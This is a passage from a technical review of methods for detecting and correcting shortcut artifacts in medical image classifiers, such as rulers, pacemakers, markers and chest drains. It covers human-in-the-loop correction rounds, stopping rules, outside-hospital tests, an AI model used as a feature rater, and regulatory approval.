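Part-prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are typical patches learned from the training images. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces a correction loop for these networks called ProtoPDebug. In each round, a person looks at every prototype on the training images that activate it most and marks the prototypes that show an artifact. The network then trains with a penalty for using anything similar to the marked patches and a reward for keeping prototypes the person marked as good. The loop ends when the person finds nothing more to mark.

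New artifacts appeared during these sessions, unlike in the three rounds on skin lesions. On photographs of five bird species, the first prototypes included branches and sky. After the person rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a chain instead. The person accepted all prototypes after two rounds of corrections, and average F1 had risen from 0.56 to 0.62.

A harder test used chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, and the test images came from different collections than the training images. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after four rounds, which is a large improvement but still a low score for a network whose prototypes a person has just approved. Either some artifacts remained or the network had not learned enough valid signs of the disease from 250 positive training images, and the stopping rule doesn't show which.

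Each of these rounds needs a person to give feedback and someone to retrain the network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) note in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that repeating this even a few times can take days or weeks. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the features and prototypes fixed and computes a whole set of last layers that perform about equally well on the training data. When a person rejects a prototype, the method finds a model in the set that doesn't use it, in seconds. If every model in the set needs the prototype, the method reports that.

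Despite the speed, the model still needs to be checked again. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on another, quite different one. If the second prototype also showed an artifact, the model would now depend more on that artifact. Performance on the training data would not reveal this, because relying on the artifact gives correct answers there.

### Repeated interventions without retraining

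Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, repeated a correction inside a model whose weights never change. They start by comparing heatmaps from three models:

- the audited model, which predicts the diagnosis
- a reference model, trained for the same task on data balanced so that the suspected attribute doesn't predict the diagnosis
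- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself, such as the patient's recorded sex

They divide each heatmap into a grid and rank the cells by attribution. This gives three lists of ranks for an image: $u$ for the audited model, $w$ for the reference and $v$ for the attribute model. A linear regression then removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever $w$ can predict. The *shortcut alignment* is the correlation between the remainders:

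$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \operatorname{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big)$$

A positive value means that the audited model ranks regions like the attribute model, even after controlling for the reference model. A similar score compares the audited model with the reference model, controlling for the attribute model. Each grid cell's contribution to the two scores gives a pair of maps per image, which the team sorts into recurring patterns called *spatial shortcut groups*. In chest X-rays, for example, some groups centered on the breast shadow instead of the lungs.

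To intervene, the team weakens the network's internal features where the shortcut map dominates and strengthens them where the task map dominates. It then recomputes the maps and weakens the shortcut regions again, for five interventions in total. The table gives results for a vision transformer, using the group maps. The second and third columns show how much the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank, in points.

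| Images and attribute | Gap reduction after one | Gap reduction after five | Accuracy change after five | Shortcut alignment, first → fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 12.8 | 20.3 | −0.4 | 0.062 → 0.003 |
| Birds, background | 9.7 | 17.7 | +4.5 | 0.036 → −0.019 |
| Faces, gender | 4.0 | 9.8 | +0.1 | 0.110 → −0.025 |
| Tissue samples, hospital | 3.1 | 6.6 | +1.1 | 0.058 → 0.051 |
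| ISIC 2019, image source | 7.4 | 6.5 | +1.5 | 0.079 → 0.078 |

Repetition helped on four of the five datasets but not on ISIC 2019. The attribute in ISIC 2019 was the collection an image came from, which can show in the color and resolution of the whole image. Weakening particular regions is poorly suited to correcting such a shortcut, and the alignment barely moved, from 7.4 to 6.5. That drop may be chance, since the first figure had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across trained models. The four interventions after the first brought no benefit, so a different kind of correction would make more sense than a sixth.

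Even the good result on chest X-rays left a gap of about 17 points, down from 36.9, while the reference model had a gap of only 10. A team that has enough balanced data to train the reference could use it instead of the audited model, so the interventions are more useful for studying a model that the team can't replace. They also address the same known attribute every time, so they don't show what happens when each round corrects a different artifact.

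### When to stop

The simplest rule, used in the 2023 pseudocode and in ProtoPDebug, is to stop when the search finds no more artifacts. This rule is only as reliable as the search. Testing the model on edited images is a more reliable way to decide when to stop, but the choice of what to measure matters.

A rule that stops the cycle when no single edit changes a prediction can stop it too early. Suppose the lesion has strength 2, the ruler and ink have 1.5 each, and every melanoma in the data has both. The margin is 5. Removing the ruler turns its +1.5 into −1.5, which leaves a margin of 2, so the model still predicts melanoma. The same is true for ink. Removing both leaves a margin of −1, and the model misses the melanoma. In Alavi's test with eight shortcuts that supported one another, the rule found nothing in three of five runs.

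A safer rule is to measure the score instead of the prediction, and to stop when no edit changes the score more than a harmless edit does. In the example, removing the ruler lowers the margin by 3, which is easy to detect. This rule found all eight shortcuts. However, the harmless edit must be the same kind of edit as the real one. When Alavi used generic pixel changes for comparison, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. With placebo edits as the comparison, it flagged none. For a band-aid, the plain skin-colored patch from the confirmation step is a suitable placebo.

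Achara and colleagues use a shortcut alignment of zero as a reference point because interventions beyond it may become unstable, but zero is not clearly optimal. On the bird images, the gap had shrunk by 13.9 points at the last intervention with positive alignment and by 17.7 after the fifth, while the gain in accuracy fell from 5.2 points to 4.5.

| Stop when | May stop too early if | May continue too long if |
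|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing suspicious | The artifact is invisible or too common to stand out | People keep flagging valid features |
| No single edit changes a prediction | Several artifacts support one another | Edits also damage the lesion |
| No edit changes the score more than a placebo | Nobody has thought to edit the artifact | The remaining effects are too weak to matter |
| Shortcut alignment reaches zero | The average hides images that still have high alignment | The shortcut has no clear location |
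| The worst group reaches a target set in advance | The test groups leave out an artifact | The images don't contain enough valid evidence to reach it |

It makes sense to combine the placebo test with a target for the worst group, and to add a test on images in which all known artifacts point to the wrong class at once. For ISIC 2019, these would be moles with a ruler and ink beside them, and melanomas with a band-aid and a reflection but no ruler or ink. If the model still classifies these images well, the known artifacts no longer outweigh the lesion, even in combination.

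Every round should repeat the tests for all earlier artifacts, since correcting the model's reliance on rulers could bring back some reliance on ink. The team should leave one set of cutouts unused until it has decided to stop, or repeated testing will gradually tune the model to the test images.

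## Complete cases from radiology and endoscopy

Pahde and colleagues ran several rounds only on images of skin lesions. On X-rays and endoscopy images, they completed at most one round per artifact, and for two real artifacts they stopped before the correction. The table shows how far they got with each artifact.

| Images | Artifact | Methods that found it | Masks | Correction results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
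| Hand X-rays | "L" marker (real) | CRP | Yes | Yes |
| Chest X-rays | Pacemaker (real) | SpRAy, channel clustering | Yes | No |
| Chest X-rays | Brightness (inserted) | SpRAy, PCX | Not possible | Yes |
| Endoscopy | Insertion tube (real) | PCX, channel clustering | Yes | No |
| Endoscopy | Timestamp (inserted) | SpRAy, PCX, channel clustering | Yes | Yes |

### Hand X-rays and the "L" marker

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Pahde and colleagues used a public set of 12,611 such images and divided the ages into five groups, from 0–46 months to 183–228 months, so that a classifier could predict the group.

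CRP revealed the lead "L" marker, which SpRAy had missed. The marker's apparent size gives a clue to the child's age. The team fitted a CAV, used it to cut markers out of the X-rays, and pasted markers cut from random images into the test set. The pasted markers lowered the VGG-16's accuracy from 78.6% to 62.2%.

The team then fine-tuned the last dense layers of three networks. Each cell gives percent accuracy first on the original test images, then on images with a pasted marker.

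| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 / 62.2 | 75.9 / 66.6 | 78.1 / 73.6 |
| RRR | 78.5 / 65.7 | 75.6 / 68.9 | 78.0 / 74.3 |
| CDEP | 78.7 / 63.9 | 74.9 / 66.6 | – |
| P-ClArC | 78.7 / 62.6 | 76.1 / 67.7 | 77.9 / 74.0 |
| A-ClArC | 78.1 / 64.2 | 76.1 / 74.4 | 77.7 / 72.9 |

In the VGG-16, RRR cut the marker's share of the relevance by about two thirds, from 29.6% to 9.6%. F1 rose from 61.4 to 66.1 on images with a pasted marker and from 76.6 to 77.4 on the original images. But the accuracy gap between the two test sets shrank by only about a fifth, from 16.4 points to 12.8, so the heatmaps make the correction look more complete than it was.

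The ResNet-18 shows the opposite pattern. A-ClArC reduced its gap from 9.3 points to 1.7, although the marker's share of the relevance barely changed (23.3% to 21.4%). F1 on the original images fell from 72.5 to 70.3 while accuracy stayed about the same, so predictions probably got worse for some age groups and better for others.

Pasting in markers tests this shortcut imperfectly because the shortcut depends on the marker's size, not just its presence. A random pasted marker adds an object, may cover part of a bone, and may leave the X-ray with two markers of different sizes. A cleaner test would enlarge the marker already in the image and check whether the predicted age falls. Enlarging a patch of empty background by the same amount would be the control.

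Pahde and colleagues don't report searching the corrected networks again for artifacts or testing them at another hospital. Testing at another hospital would be especially informative because hospitals may use markers of different sizes.

### Chest X-rays, pacemakers and brightness

CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to recognize cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using the 28,878 images that other researchers had labeled for pacemakers. Pacemakers appear mainly in the images with cardiomegaly.

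In the tenth convolutional layer of a VGG-16, images with pacemakers formed a clear outlier cluster, and so did the channels that responded to pacemakers.

Labeling quality depended heavily on the layer, with a CAV's average precision ranging from 0.16 in an early layer of the VGG-16 to 0.87 in a later one. In the last block of a ResNet50, a single neuron did better than the CAV, reaching 0.95 compared with 0.77. The team picked that neuron using labeled validation images, so this approach requires a small labeled set first. As with rulers, the ranking also exposed a labeling error, since one high-scoring image contained a pacemaker but had no pacemaker label.

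A mask that covers a pacemaker's wires also covers part of the heart, because the wires run into it. Masks for rulers don't have this kind of overlap. With a pacemaker mask, RRR would penalize the network for using some of the pixels it needs to judge the heart's size. RR-ClArC may be a safer first choice, provided the CAV doesn't also capture heart size.

The team reports no insertion test and no correction for pacemakers. The search shows that pacemakers contribute to predictions, but not how many diagnoses would change without them. Ordinary test accuracy would be a poor measure of a correction, because a pacemaker is a real sign of heart trouble. A network that stops using it may score lower on images from the same hospital even if the correction worked as intended. The fairer test is accuracy on enlarged hearts without a pacemaker and normal-sized hearts with one.

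#### Inserted brightness

For the correction experiments, the team instead brightened 10% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The networks learned to treat brightness as a sign of the condition. When the team brightened every test image, the false positive rate rose from 7% to 58% in the VGG-16, from 9% to 73% in the ResNet50 and from 12% to 97% in the vision transformer.

Brightness was much easier to detect than pacemakers, even in early layers. This fits earlier work described in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), in which noise across the whole image emerged in early layers and a small red square emerged in later ones.

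Brightness can't be isolated with a mask, so the team tested only the methods that use a CAV. Each table cell gives accuracy on the original images, then on brightened ones.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.31 |
| P-ClArC | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
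| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.32 |

RR-ClArC nearly eliminated the problem in both convolutional networks without lowering accuracy on the original images. For the ResNet50, the team selected the strongest penalty it had tried, so a stronger one might have closed the remaining 3-point gap.

None of the corrections helped the vision transformer much, even though a CAV in its last layer had ranked the brightened images perfectly, with an average precision of 1.0. Detecting an artifact with a CAV therefore doesn't guarantee that a correction along a CAV will work.

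### Endoscopy, insertion tubes and timestamps

HyperKvasir contains 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, in 23 classes. Pahde and colleagues merged these into "disease", which includes polyps and ulcerative colitis, for example, and "no disease", which includes findings such as normal views of the bowel and stomach. The endoscope's insertion tube is visible in some images, mainly those without disease. A network that treats the tube as a sign of health could miss disease when the tube is in view.

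In a VGG-16, the images with a tube formed a coherent group, but the group was not an outlier. PCX found a prototype whose typical images all showed the tube, and channel clustering found channels that responded to the tube. But the channels most relevant to the prototype did not clearly respond to the tube, so the network may be using something else that these images have in common.

Two of the "no disease" classes are retroflex views, in which the doctor bends the tip of the endoscope back so that the camera looks along its own tube. This probably explains much of the link between tubes and healthy images. The prototype could therefore stand for the unusual angle, or for the part of the stomach or rectum that doctors inspect this way, rather than the tube. Pasting tubes into images of diseased tissue would help to test this. If the network then classified more of them as healthy, and a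 plain patch of the same shape had no such effect, the tube itself would be the cause.

Pahde and colleagues show example masks for the tube but report no retrieval precision, insertion test or correction results for it. The artifact has therefore been found and outlined but not yet confirmed.

#### Inserted timestamps

The team also added a timestamp to 10% of the training images with disease, imitating the text that some devices print on their pictures. When every test image had a timestamp, the VGG-16's false positive rate rose from 2% to 39%.

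The true outline of the timestamp is known, which makes it possible to compare layers for labeling and for drawing masks. These are the results for a CAV in the VGG-16:

| Convolutional layer | Average precision for finding images | Overlap of computed and true masks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The fourth layer was best at finding affected images but produced the worst masks, so a team that used it for both tasks would find most of the timestamps but outline them badly. In the ResNet50, the third block was best at finding affected images, with an average precision of 0.96, while the second block produced the best masks.

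The next table gives accuracy on the original images, then on images with a timestamp.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| RRR, true masks | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.54 |
| RRR, computed masks with a sharp edge | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.76 | – |
| RR-ClArC | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
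| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.42 |

In the VGG-16, RRR with true masks raised accuracy on timestamped images from 0.67 to 0.96, nearly matching its accuracy on the original images. Computed masks did nearly as well, at 0.94 to 0.95, so an overlap of roughly 0.6 may be good enough for this purpose. The ResNet50 benefited less from RRR but greatly from RR-ClArC, as it had with the black circle on skin images.

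Even with true masks, RRR raised the vision transformer's accuracy only from 0.42 to 0.54, so it still misclassified nearly half of the timestamped images. Switching to a convolutional network would make more sense here than continuing to adjust the penalty, because both convolutional networks were more accurate to begin with and the team could correct them almost completely.

### Do results for inserted artifacts carry over to real ones?

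The 2025 study found and annotated real artifacts, but it reports correction results only for inserted ones: the black circle, the timestamp, the brightness change and the noise in the heart recordings. Inserted artifacts make an experiment easier to control. But unlike a brightness change, a pacemaker varies in shape and position, overlaps with the heart, and provides true information about the patient, and these differences matter for correction.

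In the 2023 study, Pahde and colleagues also wrote the words "Clever Hans" on half of the hand X-rays in the youngest age group, so the table can compare this text directly with the real "L" marker. The third column gives the accuracy each network lost when the team added the artifact to the test images, and the last two show how much of that loss each correction recovered, in percentage points.

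| Network | Artifact | Lost before correction | Recovered by RRR | Recovered by A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | "L" marker | 16.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| VGG-16 | Inserted text | 66.7 | 44.9 | 51.1 |
| ResNet-18 | "L" marker | 9.3 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Inserted text | 14.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | "L" marker | 4.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Inserted text | 21.1 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

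The inserted text did more damage than the real marker in every network. In the VGG-16, both corrections recovered most of the loss from the text but little from the marker, so testing only the text would have led to a large overestimate of how well they work on the real marker.

Results on the text also did not predict which correction would work better for the marker. In the VGG-16, A-ClArC did better than RRR on the text but worse on the marker. In the ResNet-18, it did slightly worse than RRR on the text but much better on the marker.

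Inserted artifacts are not always easier to correct than real ones, though. On skin images, RRR recovered about a third of the accuracy that the VGG-16 lost to band-aids, but only a fifth of what it lost to inserted text. Inserted artifacts are best used to check that the code works and to rule out methods that fail even under good conditions. The choice between the remaining methods should be based on cutouts of the real artifact.

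The 2023 review *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues) noted that tool kits for measuring and reducing bias had mostly been used outside medicine. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tested corrections for a real artifact, chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Its own methods, which leave the network's features unchanged, outperformed all the alternatives by a wide margin.

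### What tests at other hospitals show

Neither Reveal to Revise study tested a corrected network on images from another hospital or on new patients as they arrived. The history of COVID-19 detection shows why such tests matter and what they can miss.

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Many of these groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of a marker or the position of the patient, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This is a more extreme form of the band-aid problem because it affects every image.

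DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays collected mostly from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from a single American hospital. The network did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

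They then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. Performance again dropped sharply on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. These differences were apparently enough to create new shortcuts.

A drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes, so DeGrave and colleagues checked two of them. Simpler models did not generalize any better, which counts against the network's complexity as the cause. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so it is unlikely that the Spanish positives were just harder to recognize.

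Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, among other things. To test the markers' effect, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase in the odds of about a millionfold. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker swap did, and that only four raised the negative image's score by more. This is strong evidence that the markers affected the model's output for that pair of images. The method would also suit the "L" marker on hand X-rays, because it replaces a marker instead of adding a second one.

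According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), at least one of the affected models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone there used it for diagnosis. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors normally relied on laboratory tests.

#### Shortcuts that also work elsewhere

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model can pass a test at another hospital and still rely on shortcuts. They found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they hadn't trained on. Very sick patients often can't stand for the usual back-to-front picture, so the direction of the beam may predict disease almost everywhere. A network that uses it would do fairly well at a new hospital without recognizing the disease. They conclude that genuine signs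 of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

The same problem arises in other fields. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for prostate biopsies, notes that some scanners may have digitized more of the severe cases. If the validation images have the same link between scanner and severity, the results will look too good.

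Masking parts of the image can also expose some of these shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and checked whether networks could still classify them. Every network trained on PadChest, one of the Spanish collections, did better than chance under every masking method. A team could run this check on the hand X-rays by covering the bones. Accuracy well above chance would show that the rest of the image still indicates age, although the shape of the mask may itself reveal the size of the hand.

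#### An outside test after a correction

The COVID-19 study diagnosed the problem but did not correct the networks. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a corrected network on outside data. Their method isn't part of Reveal to Revise, and the shortcuts they studied are other diseases rather than artifacts. For example, sick patients often have several conditions, so a network may give a higher score for a hernia because the image shows a lung mass.

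RoentMod is an image generator that adds a chosen disease to an existing chest X-ray. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, though they saw no real images for comparison. For the six diseases the team kept, the edit added the right finding in 89% to 99% of cases. When the team added one disease to normal X-rays, four existing networks also raised their scores for the other diseases. In one network, adding a lung mass typically raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points, depending on the finding.

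Cooke and colleagues then trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 generated ones. In internal tests, its AUC was 3–19% higher than that of a network trained only on real images from the same collection. In external tests, on X-rays from Stanford and Spain, its AUC was 1–11% higher for five of the six diseases.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing shortcuts, because the comparison network was an existing one, not a copy trained the same way without the generated images. Other differences in training may explain part of the gain. The correction also went slightly too far. Each generated image had only one disease added, and the new network tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Networks trained on much larger collections still did better on the outside images.

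Tests on outside data are uncommon in some fields, even for ordinary models. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in only 18.8% of studies, and models typically performed worse on the outside data.

Pacemakers would probably be the easiest of the three cases to test this way. MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, is available to researchers and has labels for cardiomegaly. A team could use the CAV to find pacemakers in it, have a radiologist check the top-ranked images, and run both the corrected and the uncorrected network. The most informative images would again be those showing an enlarged heart without a pacemaker or a normal-sized heart with one.

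## Where people are still needed

People still do several tasks in a round, including checking which X-rays really show a pacemaker. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues described every step of the cycle as semi-automated and listed three tasks for domain experts: validating unusual concepts, inspecting the images that the ranking flags, and deciding what the model should unlearn. They added that model developers and domain experts should ideally examine the model's behavior together.

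### Decisions in one round

| Decision | What it requires | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Name what a cluster or channel shows | Seeing what the examples have in common | Developer and clinician together |
| Judge whether the feature is medical evidence | Knowledge of the disease and of how clinics take their pictures | Clinician |
| Check the top-ranked images | Recognizing the artifact, even when it is faint | Trained annotator for rulers, clinician for pacemakers or faint ink |
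| Choose the layer, method and penalty | Knowledge of the network, and results on validation images | Developer |
| Choose what to unlearn, and for which classes | Results of the insertion test, and a view of which errors harm patients | Both |
| Accept a loss of clean accuracy | Results for each class, and the seriousness of each kind of error | Clinician, using the developer's figures |
| Stop | Audit results, and targets set before the first round | Both, with whoever is responsible for the device |

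Naming a feature and judging it take different knowledge. A developer can name a cluster "blue tint", but it takes a dermatologist to recognize a possible blue-white veil. The dermatologist may not know that one hospital's camera makes every picture slightly blue, so someone who knows how the images were collected may also need to help.

Checking ranked images often doesn't require the domain experts Pahde and colleagues assign to it, since anyone can recognize an artifact such as a ruler. An annotator can sort the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to clinicians, which saves the clinicians time.

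Accepting a loss of accuracy may look like a technical decision, but it depends on medical priorities. In the 2023 band-aid experiment, the RRR penalty lowered the VGG-16's accuracy by 2.1 points on the original images and raised it by 2.9 points on images with a pasted band-aid. If a share $q$ of a clinic's images contain a band-aid, the overall change is roughly

$$\Delta = 2.9\,q - 2.1\,(1-q)$$

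which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.42. Few clinics are likely to have band-aids in 42% of their pictures, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the correction. But accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed melanoma as equally bad. A clinician could reasonably accept the correction at a much lower share if the results for each class showed that it prevented missed melanomas.

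### How much work people do

In 2023, Pahde and colleagues wrote that their cycle needs only "a minimal amount of human interaction". Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 paper tests this. Neither reports how many hours people worked, how closely judges agreed or how many artifacts the search missed.

The claim is most convincing for masks, because computing them replaces hours of outlining by hand. It is less convincing for searching and labeling. If a team searches the eight lesion classes of ISIC 2019 with three methods and finds five groups in each plot, someone has to interpret 120 groups. If the annotation loop takes six passes of 100 images for each of four artifacts, someone also has to check 2,400 images, which takes almost seven hours at ten seconds each. This still saves work, because it is less than a tenth of the dataset, but these estimates don't include insertion tests, discussions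 or later rounds.

Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, did measure effort, although for outdoor scenes instead of medical images. Their system divides a picture into regions such as sky, trees and buildings. It highlights regions where the model may be wrong, lets a person correct a whole region with one click, and copies the correction to similar regions in other pictures.

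In the user study, twelve people each corrected 20 images. Corrections took an average of 24 seconds per image with the new system, 54 seconds with click-based refinement, and 95 seconds with labeling pixels by hand. After people had corrected 50 images, the system could apply 62% of the edits to similar regions automatically.

These times don't apply directly to Reveal to Revise, because deciding whether redness around a mole is medical evidence may take much longer than marking a patch of sky. Shaeri and colleagues also report that experts gave better corrections than non-experts, which supports involving clinicians, but they give no figures for the difference. All 12 participants had a background in either computer vision or environmental monitoring, so it is unclear who counted as a non-expert.

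Their system copies a correction automatically only if the similarity score is at least 0.85 and two kinds of image features agree. Otherwise, it can send the correction to a person to confirm. A team labeling rulers in the annotation loop could likewise accept the highest-scoring images automatically and inspect only the uncertain ones. It would have to set the cutoff using labeled images, because artifact scores have no absolute meaning.

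### Limits of human judges

Some concepts are hard for anyone to recognize by eye, such as the brightness change in chest X-rays. A person looking at examples for a brightness channel may see only ordinary X-rays, because the images contain no unusual object. Plotting the examples' average brightness against that of the rest of the class would probably help more than another heatmap.

People also miss visible artifacts, as the unlabeled rulers and pacemakers among the high-scoring images showed. A team can estimate how many artifacts it has missed by having two groups search independently. If the first group finds $n_1$ artifacts, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

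$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For example, if the groups find 6 and 5 artifacts, with 3 in common, the estimate is 10. Together they have found 8, so about 2 are probably still missing. The true number may be higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious artifacts and miss the subtle ones.

Clinicians may also disagree about whether a feature is evidence. Simple agreement can make this problem look small, because most features are uncontroversial. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

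$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. Suppose two dermatologists review 100 concepts and each calls 20 of them artifacts, but only 12 are the same. They agree on 84 concepts in total, including 72 that both consider valid. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is only moderate. They should discuss the 16 disputed concepts before anyone corrects the model.

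Reviewers may also approve a flawed model because its heatmaps look sensible. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps still gave the flawed classifier a neutral median rating. Dermatologists reviewing skin images might do better or worse. A team can test its reviewers by mixing in heatmaps from networks with a deliberately inserted shortcut, without telling them which ones they are. If the reviewers approve many of these networks, their approval of the real model is weak evidence.

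### Automating the judge

Automatic naming can help with the first decision in the table. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues compared the concepts inside a melanoma classifier with predefined concepts. Some came from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognize melanoma by its asymmetry, border, color, diameter and evolution. Others described benign lesions, other skin diseases and artifacts known from earlier work. The team then used CRP to measure each concept's importance for predicting "melanoma" or "other".

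The classifier had learned valid concepts, such as the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. But it also relied strongly on red skin and blue band-aids when predicting "other", and used scale bars slightly more when predicting "melanoma". All three artifacts were already known, so the result shows that the method can check a model against an existing list, but not that it would recognize a new artifact. People still have to write the list and judge any concept that doesn't match it.

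An automated judge can also detect patterns in heatmaps that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, classifiers trained to tell whether an explanation came from a model with a shortcut did so almost perfectly on images of computer-generated shapes, even when the images did not contain the artifact. However, training such a classifier requires knowing beforehand how the explanations of flawed and sound models differ, and a team facing an unknown artifact doesn't know that.

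#### AI ratings of chest X-ray features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) went further in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* by having an AI model judge which features were medical evidence. The classifier's task was to recognize pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in CheXpert images. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which shows clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The team made this shortcut as strong as possible by training the classifier on 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither.

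The procedure had five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the internal features of RAD-DINO, an image network for X-rays, to get 12,288 components.
2. Keep the 120 components that best separate X-rays with and without a collapsed lung.
3. For each component, show Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, the five X-rays that activate it most, with the active areas highlighted. Ask for a score from 0 to 10.
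4. Use the components that score at least 8 to rank a separate pool of 600 X-rays, and compute the directions that separate the highest-ranked images from the lowest-ranked ones within each diagnosis.
5. Train a linear classifier on RAD-DINO's features, penalizing its reliance on those directions, much as RR-ClArC does.

The team compared two prompts:

| | Tube prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
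| What the AI model knew about the data | Every collapsed lung comes with a drain | Some cues may happen to correlate with the diagnosis |
| What it scored | How specifically the component marks a tube, drain, catheter or line | How clearly the component marks something other than evidence of a collapsed lung |
| Components kept | 24 | 38 |
| Examples | Drains in various positions | Drains, ECG leads, printed text, image borders |

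Fel and colleagues divided the images into four groups by whether a collapsed lung and a drain were present. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. With directions from the AI ratings, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. With either prompt, the selected directions together captured 0.98 of the direction computed from drain labels, which people can check, where 1 is a perfect match. Eight random directions would capture only about 0.1.

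These results measure the corrected classifier, not the accuracy of individual ratings, and they include no comparison with radiologists. The overlap between the prompts roughly indicates how reliable the ratings are. The general prompt included medical devices among spurious cues, so all 24 components that the tube prompt identified should have scored high under it too, but only 18 scored 8 or higher. The other six, a quarter of the total, each have at least one questionable score.

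The improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The balanced classifier's 56.0% accuracy is barely better than guessing between two answers, so matching it does not make a classifier fit for clinical use.

The experiment also needed drain labels, although the AI model never saw them. The team used them to balance the pool of 600 X-rays and to choose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images. A team facing an unknown artifact would have no such labels, so its search would probably produce less accurate directions, and it would have no direct way to tell which setting worked best.

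An AI judge is therefore more useful for sorting candidates than for making the final decision. If it flags 38 of 120 components, a radiologist could review those 38 and a random 20 of the rest, which is about half the work of reviewing all 120. Reviewing the flagged components would catch genuine signs of disease that were wrongly flagged as artifacts, and the random sample would show how often the judge misses an artifact.

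### Approving a corrected medical model

Correcting a classifier that is part of a medical device already on sale changes the device. In the United States, manufacturers generally have to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, according to the health policy firm McDermott+ in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. A correction that changes which lesions the software classifies as melanoma seems likely to meet that condition, even if it is made with P-ClArC, which changes the network's predictions but not its weights.

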